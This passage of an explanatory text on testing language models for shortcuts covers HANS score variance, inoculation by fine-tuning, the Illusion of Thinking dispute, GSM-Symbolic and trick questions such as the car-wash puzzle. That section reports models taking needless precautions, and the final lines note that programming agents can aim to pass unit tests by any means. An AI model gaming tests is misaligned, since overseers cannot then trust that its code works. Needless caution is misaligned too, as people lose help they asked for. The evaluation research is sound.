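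The correction can be very large for HANS. The conflicting lexical overlap items come from five templates of 1,000 items each. Averaged over the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, accuracy on the five templates was 19%, 41%, 33%, 45% and 1%, for a mean of 28%. Treating the 5,000 items as independent gives a margin of error of about 1 point. Treating the five templates as a sample of the sentence patterns the test could have used gives an interval from about 6% to 50%.

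The narrow interval is suitable for a claim about these five patterns, but a claim about word overlap in general needs the wide one. The only way to narrow the wide interval is to write more templates.

### Variation between training runs

A confidence interval for one trained model does not show what would happen if the developer trained it again. The 100 copies of BERT differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI's ordinary test, any two copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of items. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all were wrong on 526.

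| HANS items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Conflicting, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Conflicting, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |
| Aligned, lexical overlap | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 point |

The 16% that BERT scored on the conflicting lexical overlap items in the original HANS experiment was thus one of many possible results. If a researcher trains one model with a debiasing method and one without, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 17 points from chance alone. Even with ten runs of each, the averages would have to differ by about 11 points to be convincing evidence of an improvement.

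The copies may also have learned different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work in which Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 copies by their scores on the lexical overlap items. The better copies and those that relied on the shortcut were in separate regions of low training error. A mean of 28% might not describe either group well, so the individual scores are worth publishing too.

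Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why scores on such tests vary so much. They trained each of several models ten times and split the variance in accuracy into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of items, and Cᵢ is 1 if the model gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise. The first part comes from each item changing on its own, and the second from items changing together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but the first part alone would have produced only 0.10. On MNLI, the standard deviation was 0.24 points, and the first part alone would have produced 0.18.

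HANS's overall standard deviation is much smaller than the 12 points in the table because it averages over the whole test, which includes many stable items. The items that changed mostly did so in groups, and HANS's templates appeared as blocks in Zhou and colleagues' chart of the correlations. Adding more items from the same templates would therefore not make the score more stable. Items from natural sources varied less. On EQUATE, a test of reasoning about quantities, BERT's standard deviation was 0.66 points on the natural items and 3.47 on the artificial ones.

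The researchers also tried choosing the best version of each model, using 80% of HANS to decide when to stop training and the other 20% to test. Mean accuracy was 64.3%, up from 61.6% when they chose by MNLI score, but the standard deviation hardly changed. They recommend training each model several times and reporting both parts of the variance.

Some variation between runs comes from the test items rather than the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but the researchers estimated that it would be only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar items. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

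### Variation between prompts

People who cannot retrain a language model can still vary the wording of their prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed ordinary test questions in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra quotation marks or irrelevant context. They averaged the drop in accuracy across six multiple-choice tests.

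For changes to individual words, the largest drop averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. These are worst cases, because the researchers took the most harmful change of each type on each test. A single type of change also changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

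Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Suppose two models each average 75% over four versions of each question's prompt. If one model gets the same three quarters of the questions right in every version, all its variance comes from the questions. The other gets every question right in three versions and wrong in the fourth, so its variance is entirely due to the prompts. Prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. The prompt shares are upper limits, because the models answered each version only once and some answers might have changed even with the same prompt.

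These were ordinary tests, but prompt wording can matter even more on a counterexample set. If a new prompt makes a model output "non-entailment" more often, its score will rise on HANS's conflicting items and fall on the aligned ones. The gap between the two scores would shrink even though the model uses shared words in the same way. An evaluator should therefore run both halves with several prompts, calculate the gap for each and report the range. The versions of an item are not independent, so any resampling to estimate uncertainty should keep them together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with paraphrases.

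## Other explanations for a low score

A model may score low on cue-conflicting items because it relies on the shortcut, because the items are faulty, or because it cannot do the task at all. Measuring the score more precisely does not show which explanation is correct. The table lists the main alternatives to shortcut reliance and a check for each.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
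|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous labels | Have several people label the items without seeing the intended answers | The model does much better on items where people agree with the intended answer |
| Items that are hard for people too | Test people on both the cue-aligned and the cue-conflicting items | People lose about as many points as the model |
| Unfamiliar format | Put cue-aligned items in the same format | The model fails those as well |
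| A missing skill | Test the skill on items without the cue | The model fails those as well |
| Too little relevant training data | Train the model on a few similar items and retest it | The score recovers |

A model that scores low because it lacked relevant training data may still be relying on a shortcut, since that lack is often why it learned one. BERT did far better on HANS after training on similar items, but its original errors had followed the word-overlap cue.

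Disputed labels distort scores most when a test contains only items that a model got wrong. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that disagreements between people who label language data often reflect different judgments rather than mistakes. Even a careful person will therefore sometimes differ from the majority, and would score 0% on a test made up of only those items.

The pattern of errors can help to separate a shortcut from a missing skill. In one test in *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) gave BERT, trained on MNLI, pairs of sentences to classify. For example, the premise that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land implies that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but not that they have promised to lend Italy. BERT got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right but only 2.3% of the contradictory ones,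 as a model relying on shared words would.

The other kind involved numbers. If a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2, but it may not have lasted 8. These pairs also share nearly all their words, so a model relying on overlap should label almost all of them as entailed. BERT correctly labeled only half of the entailed pairs, 55% of the contradictory ones and 2% of the neutral ones. Word overlap alone cannot explain that pattern, and BERT seems to have been unable to compare the numbers.

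### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out whether a model fails because of its training data or because of its own limits. They expose it to a small dose of the difficult items, as a vaccine exposes a patient to a pathogen. Their method works on any challenge set, a broader term that covers counterexample sets and other deliberately difficult tests. It has four steps:

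1. Train the model on the original data, then test it on both the original test set and the challenge set.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge items that are not in the test. Stop when accuracy on a separate part of the original data has not improved for five passes through the new items.
3. Test the model on both sets again.
4. Repeat with different numbers of challenge items, since the size of the dose may affect the result.

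Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In Outcome 1, the model's score on the challenge set rises to match its original score, which doesn't fall. This suggests that the original training data lacked examples like those in the challenge set. In Outcome 2, neither score changes much, which suggests that the model has trouble learning the task. In Outcome 3, the original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two sets then conflict in some way, perhaps because they have different proportions of each label or contain different cues.

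They tried the method on five NLI "stress tests" by Naik and colleagues, using ESIM and DA, both of which had also done badly on HANS. For reading questions, they tested BiDAF and QANet on Jia and Liang's passages with added distractors.

| Challenge set | What makes it difficult | Effect of the extra training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 100 items closed over 90% of ESIM's gap | 1 |
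| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 items closed over 90% of ESIM's gap | 1 |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs containing quantities | ESIM closed the gap with 100 items and DA with 750, but their original scores fell substantially | 3 |
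| Reading passages | A distractor at the end | 400 items closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap, but its original score fell by 7% | 3 |

The 100 items that repaired ESIM amount to less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. So few items are unlikely to have taught the model much about language, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the word overlap and negation tests had exposed gaps in the training data that were easy to fill. But the repair does not show why the model failed before. It might have relied on the word "not", or the strange added phrase might have confused it. Adding the same phrase to pairs that are already contradictions would help separate these explanations, because a model that relies on "not" should still get those pairs right.

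Outcome 2 is also less conclusive than it looks. ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on the length mismatch items than on the original test, so extra training had little gap to close. The spelling result is more informative. Liu and colleagues suspected that ESIM failed because it takes whole words as input, but a version that also took individual letters improved no more than the original. Neither result shows that the models could never learn these tasks, since the extra training used at most 1,000 items.

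An uneven mix of labels can be enough to cause Outcome 3. In another of the stress tests, on antonyms, every item is a contradiction, so the extra training would teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports Outcome 3 for a different task, where a RoBERTa model judged statements about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered items improved the model's scores on similar items but lowered its scores on the original tests.

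### A repaired score may reflect learned templates

Liu and colleagues doubted that ESIM had learned arithmetic from so few examples. When they looked at the 7,596 numerical items, they found that three simple rules answer 82% of them correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This gets all 1,235 such items right.
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This gets 2,532 of 2,664 right.
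3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This gets 2,466 of 3,697 right.

None of these rules uses the numbers, so a model could appear to have mastered numerical reasoning after learning only a few patterns in how the program generated the items. The reading passages may have the same problem, since Jia and Liang's retrained system had learned to ignore the last sentence.

Rozen and colleagues tested this objection by making the extra training items differ from the test items in a controlled way. They turned sentences from MNLI into templates and asked crowd workers for phrases to fill the slots. Each template yielded hundreds of premises, which they sorted by sentence length and grammatical depth.

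At first, the extra training seemed to work. After BERT trained on 4,000 items about lending, giving and similar acts, its accuracy on the contradictory pairs rose from almost zero to 90%, while its MNLI score fell by about 2%. BERT also seemed to learn the number items, but this took about 10,000 examples and lowered its MNLI score by up to 6.5%. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, the original training data had lacked both kinds of example.

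Results on harder variants were more mixed. For the lending sentences, training on one verb worked about as well for another, so BERT had learned more than the behaviour of a single word. But when the test sentences were complex, training on simple sentences was less effective than training on complex ones. On the simple test, models did well regardless of how complex their training sentences were.

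On items about numbers, the complexity of the sentence made little difference, but the range of the numbers mattered a great deal. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and on numbers from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training items and seemed to have levelled off, although it did much better on new items with numbers from 30 to 49. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which of two particular numbers was larger.

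Rozen and colleagues call this an inherent weakness of the model, which may go too far. Training on only 20 different numbers does little to push a model toward a general rule, and a wider range might have worked better. The result still shows why inoculation needs a second test set that differs from the extra training items. Without one, they would have concluded that BERT had learned to compare numbers.

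### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025, researchers argued over whether language models had failed a set of puzzles because they could not reason or because of how the test worked. Critics raised several alternative explanations that also apply to low scores on counterexample sets, although the puzzles were not such a set because they did not target a spurious cue.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's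 agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move failed the whole attempt. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, did better than standard models on medium-sized puzzles. But their accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero on every puzzle, at around eight disks on Tower of Hanoi. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached this collapse, despite having plenty of room left. Even giving them a correct algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve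 such problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- **Some items had no solution.** River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test included such cases and counted them as failures.
- **Long answers run into output limits.** At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. In one replication, a model had stopped partway and explained that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
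- **The models knew the method.** When Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials for a firm result.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

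The objection about output limits is much weaker. The final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes in his revised text that most models collapsed well before the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early. However, the revised paper reports that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of 1,023. Stopping early would explain a short list, but not an illegal move near its beginning.

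Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling had caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling and none at temperature zero, so randomness had helped slightly. The researchers also replied that standard programs for solving the puzzle are probably in the training data, so a model's ability to write one is little evidence of reasoning.

The evidence that an algorithm does not help is stronger for Tower of Hanoi than for the checkers puzzle, because the Hanoi algorithm determines every move. The checkers algorithm tries possible moves and backs up after a dead end, so a model that follows it still has to search.

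### What later experiments added

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the test at a time. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat. A larger boat allows many more ways to solve the puzzle, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to remove the problem of long answers, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

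In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), software kept track of the Tower of Hanoi disks and blocked illegal moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 started failing at fewer disks in this setup than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. Each test ran only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

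A much smaller model solved the puzzle when it had more help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini completed the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes.

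Voting was necessary because the model still made about one error per thousand moves. If errors were independent, a model with that error rate would produce a perfect solution 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% of the time with ten and almost never with 20. An all-or-nothing score can therefore fall to zero even when nearly every move is right.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small errors inside the model build up as the task gets longer. They asked three models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the algorithm supplied and the disks relabelled at random to prevent the use of a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. Their formula for the probability *a* of a completely correct answer is

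*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here *r* measures the amount of noise, *q* is roughly the number of ways an answer can go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. If *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. A constant amount of noise can thus produce what looks like a sudden loss of ability.

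The formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, but it did when Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a fixed procedure. A good fit does not prove that noise is the cause, because they chose *r* and *q* separately for each model and task, and another mechanism could produce a similar curve.

Together, the experiments suggest two separate difficulties. The models struggled to choose good moves without a strategy, even in short steps, and they struggled to carry out a strategy over a long answer. This reading is tentative because the experiments used different models.

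When scoring a test, evaluators should confirm that every item has a solution before counting failures, and they should report the position of the first error as well as the share of perfect answers. Changing the required output changes what the test measures. A model may be able to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi but be unable to list 1,000 moves, and neither result alone shows whether it can reason.

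### Old failures and newer models

Even a correct explanation for a failure may not apply to later models. Bowman argues that researchers often treat the failures of old systems as limits of the technology, a mistake he calls "underclaiming". His main example is Jia and Liang's test with added distractors. Papers kept citing it as evidence about current systems after newer models had halved the error rate. The table gives the F1 scores he cites.

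| System | Year | Original passages | One random distractor | Worst of several distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader comparing the latest successes with the latest published failures would often be comparing different generations of models.

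Bowman thinks underclaiming can do harm. Companies that find a system useful may stop listening to researchers who insist it does not work, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. He therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

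There is a good case for continued scepticism. Bowman accepts part of it and considers it rational to doubt impressive new benchmark scores, because earlier ones have so often led to disappointment. Old weaknesses can also persist. XLNet lost 12 points when a passage contained one random distractor, and Llama 3.1 8B, released years after HANS, still showed a strong word-overlap pattern after training on MNLI.

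These points are a reason to test a new model for an old weakness rather than assume it has one. Bowman notes that researchers tend to repeat successful results with each new generation of models, but not failures. Repeating them may not be difficult, since he expects most methods for analysing BERT to run on RoBERTa or DeBERTa without modification.

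## Testing models whose training data cannot be inspected

Retesting a known weakness is simple, but looking for a new one is harder when only the developer can see the training data and count the cues in it. General-purpose models also have no single training task, so evaluators cannot set aside an ordinary test set from the same source. Instead, they usually start with something the model has probably seen many times, such as a well-known problem or a picture of a dog, and change it so that the familiar answer is wrong. They predict the answer the model would give if it relied on the familiar version, then check whether it gives that answer.

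Memory here means recalling the answer to a particular item, while habit means applying a procedure that usually works. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an older example with ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored at least 50% with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but less than 3% with any other. The procedure is the same for every shift, so the gap probably reflects how often each shift appears in the training data.

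### Measuring a cue by editing it

An evaluator who already has a cue in mind can edit it and see how far the model's answer moves. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, describe a way to do this without labelled data. Suppose a model reads biographies and predicts whether each person is a surgeon. A second language model rewrites each biography, changing only the person's gender. The evaluator then calculates the difference in log-odds between the two predictions:

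*d* = log(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of "surgeon" for the male and female versions. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the odds are 4 and 1.5, and *d* is log(4/1.5), or about 0.98. The average of *d* over many biographies measures the strength of the cue.

Under some assumptions, *d* can also be used to infer something about the hidden training data. In this example, the odds that a biography in that data described a surgeon would have been about 2.7 times as high for men as for women. This inference requires that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, the rewriting changes only gender, and gender is unrelated to the rest of the text among people with the same occupation. Developers usually train general-purpose models further after their initial training on raw text, which can break the first assumption. It is therefore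 safer to treat *d* as a measure of the model's behaviour.

### New numbers in old mathematics problems

GSM8K is a public collection of school mathematics problems that many models may have seen in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The steps needed to solve each problem stay the same, so a model that works through them should do about as well on the new versions, and one that relies on remembering the originals should do worse.

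The study tested 25 models. The table gives some of the scores in percent, including scores on a harder variant that adds an irrelevant clause. The scores are all from 2024 and do not describe current models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
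| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Most models scored a little lower with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

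Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that most of the drops could be due to chance. Each original score comes from only 100 problems, so Gemma 2 9B's 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its score on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original scores as exact in their significance test. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Of the other four, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

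Two of those four exceptions are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error in the published results. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B each have the same score and standard deviation on the new versions as a related model trained to follow instructions. On the original problems, the scores within each pair were 17 and 13 points apart, respectively.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but doubt that extensive statistical testing would add much to their main point.

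The critics' test may have missed some real differences because it did not account for the link between each original problem and its new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that lets difficulty vary between templates. They found a significant change in eight of them, when about one would be expected by chance.

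The new versions also contain larger numbers, which could lower scores even if the model had not memorized the original problems. One original problem involves 62 toys in all, but its template uses totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points on the test, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was less than a point.

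Długosz and colleagues found the same shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. After they adjusted for it, four of the eight significant changes disappeared. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably chosen the right steps but miscalculated. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. The test therefore detected something like memorisation, but only in a few small models, which is weak support for a claim about language models in general.

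Changing more than a problem's names and numbers can produce bigger drops in accuracy, but their size depends heavily on which altered problems the researchers keep. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 2.8% on one set of altered GSM8K problems with no filter and by 12.2% with the strictest filter. For Grok 3, the drops were 1.1% and 14.0%.

### The irrelevant clause

The variant with an irrelevant clause is closer to a true counterexample set because a model that relies on the shortcut will give a particular wrong answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. A model that turns every number into an operation will subtract the five small kiwis and answer 185, as o1-mini and Llama 3 8B did.

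These drops are too large to be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues, who had dismissed most of the other differences, found that all 25 models did significantly worse on the problems with the clause than on the originals.

It is still disputed whether the added clauses were irrelevant, since a reader may assume that the five small kiwis are in the question for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their items, so the new test used 945 problems to which Claude Opus 4.6 had added clauses. Accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024.

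GPT-5.5 then removed the problems whose added clauses it judged could reasonably affect the answer, which left 117. It kept a clause saying that four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining problems, the models scored at most 2 points lower with the clauses than without them, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

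This is good evidence that these models can ignore a plainly irrelevant clause, but a language model chose which items to keep, so it may have removed the ones that fool language models. Claude Opus 4.6 also took a test that it had written. The drops were still not significant when a second judge kept 36% of the items instead of 12%, so the result depends less on one model's judgment. But with 117 items, the margin of error is about 4 points for a model with 95% accuracy, so there could still be a small effect.

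Ambiguity also cannot fully explain the results for the smaller models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. These examples should have made clear that such clauses did not matter, yet Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

### Removing facts that the answer depends on

Evaluators can also delete the information needed to apply the intended rule. If the model's score hardly changes, it must be getting its answers some other way. This method resembles a partial-input baseline, except that the evaluator tests an existing model instead of training a new one.

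*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) uses CLadder, a program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, to test models whose training data cannot be inspected. CLadder can write new questions for every test, so models cannot have memorised them, but they may have learned patterns from its published examples. For instance, a model can answer many of the questions about a treatment's average effect by comparing the first two probabilities given. A simple classifier trained on surface features like these scored 87%, about as well as current language models. Nobody can check whether a closed model was trained on CLadder's published examples.

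Each question begins with background conditions and a description of which variables affect which others. When Clarke and colleagues removed these parts, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

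Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns, but a model might instead fill in the missing facts from general knowledge. A person who reads that a drug's users recover more often, and is told nothing about other causes, might also compare the recovery rates of users and non-users. Removing facts shows that a model can answer without them, but not that it ignores them when they are there.

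The same models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test from another team, which suggests that their ability does not transfer. But the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests share some patterns. If the language models were using those patterns, they should have done better on CounterBench too.

### Familiar answers in medicine and pictures

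In a multiple-choice exam, a model may recognise the right option without working out why it is right. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from a medical exam dataset. After clinicians checked that the new option was right, 68 questions remained. A model that reasons from the patient's symptoms should choose the new option, while a model that looks for familiar combinations should choose one of the wrong diagnoses or treatments.

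All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering, lost about 9 and 16 points respectively. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, about 38 points. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

The change also makes the questions harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option rather than recognising one good treatment, so a competent doctor with slightly incomplete knowledge might also pick the best-looking treatment. Two useful controls would be to ask doctors the changed questions and to replace a wrong option with the same phrase in other questions. If a model avoids the phrase even when it is the wrong answer, its errors on the changed questions partly reflect a general tendency to avoid that answer.

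*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models count what is in a picture or recall the usual number. It used pictures of familiar things with an altered count, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. A model that answers from memory will report four legs and three stripes. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted correctly in the unaltered pictures but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones. Most of their wrong answers were the familiar number.

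Perfect scores on the unaltered pictures do not prove that the models could count, because the remembered answer is also correct for those pictures. The pattern of errors is better evidence that they relied on memory, since a model that was merely bad at counting would sometimes give answers such as three or six legs. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, which suggests that the background had been prompting the familiar answer. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image raised accuracy by just 2 points.

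### An unstated requirement

In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models gave the answer "walk", although the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance is the cue, and the habit is to recommend walking to nearby places.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the answer "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always picks the safer option will also give that answer. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. One pair changes a couch to a lamp, which the person can carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the change reversed the preferred answer.

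They call the difference between the two versions *selectivity*:

*S* = *p*(cautious option when the requirement applies) − *p*(cautious option when it does not)

A model that always gives the same answer has a selectivity of zero. The table shows results in percent for five of the ten models tested in July 2026. The last column covers only questions like the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination.

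| Model | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it does not | Selectivity | Right when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 41 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96 | 90 | 87 | – |

The questions with a requirement are cue-conflicting, in the terms used for HANS. All ten models did better on these than on the cue-aligned questions, the reverse of BERT's pattern. They were more likely to take an unnecessary precaution than to miss a necessary one. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first if only the cue-conflicting questions had been tested, but it ranked fourth for selectivity.

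The average does not show the weakness that prompted the research. GPT-5.4 answered less than half of the questions correctly when an object had to be at the destination, but it made so few errors on the other kinds of requirement that its scores there rounded to 100%. The low score comes from only 16 of the 100 pairs.

Li and colleagues tested seven models with public weights at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared each model's preference for walking to a car wash with its preference for walking to a coffee shop. Distance should not affect the car wash answer, because the car has to be there. But both preferences fell in much the same way as distance grew, though the preference for walking to the car wash was lower throughout. Six models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh,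 GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving, but it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Some "errors" on the second version are differences of taste, because driving home with a lamp is merely unnecessary, whereas walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip. The human scores are also inflated, because the same ratings were also used to choose which questions to keep.

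Prompts meant to reduce shortcut reliance can make a model more cautious without making it more selective. A prompt telling DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable made it choose the cautious option 31 points more often when there was no requirement, but no more often when there was one. Automatic grading can fail in the same way. On questions where the requirement did not apply, a language model grader told about the requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong, but it graded all 96 correctly without that information.

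### Agents and impossible tests

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by editing files and running programs. Programming agents often have access to unit tests, which check whether code produces the expected results. Passing the tests usually means the code is correct, so an agent can learn to aim for a pass by any means available.

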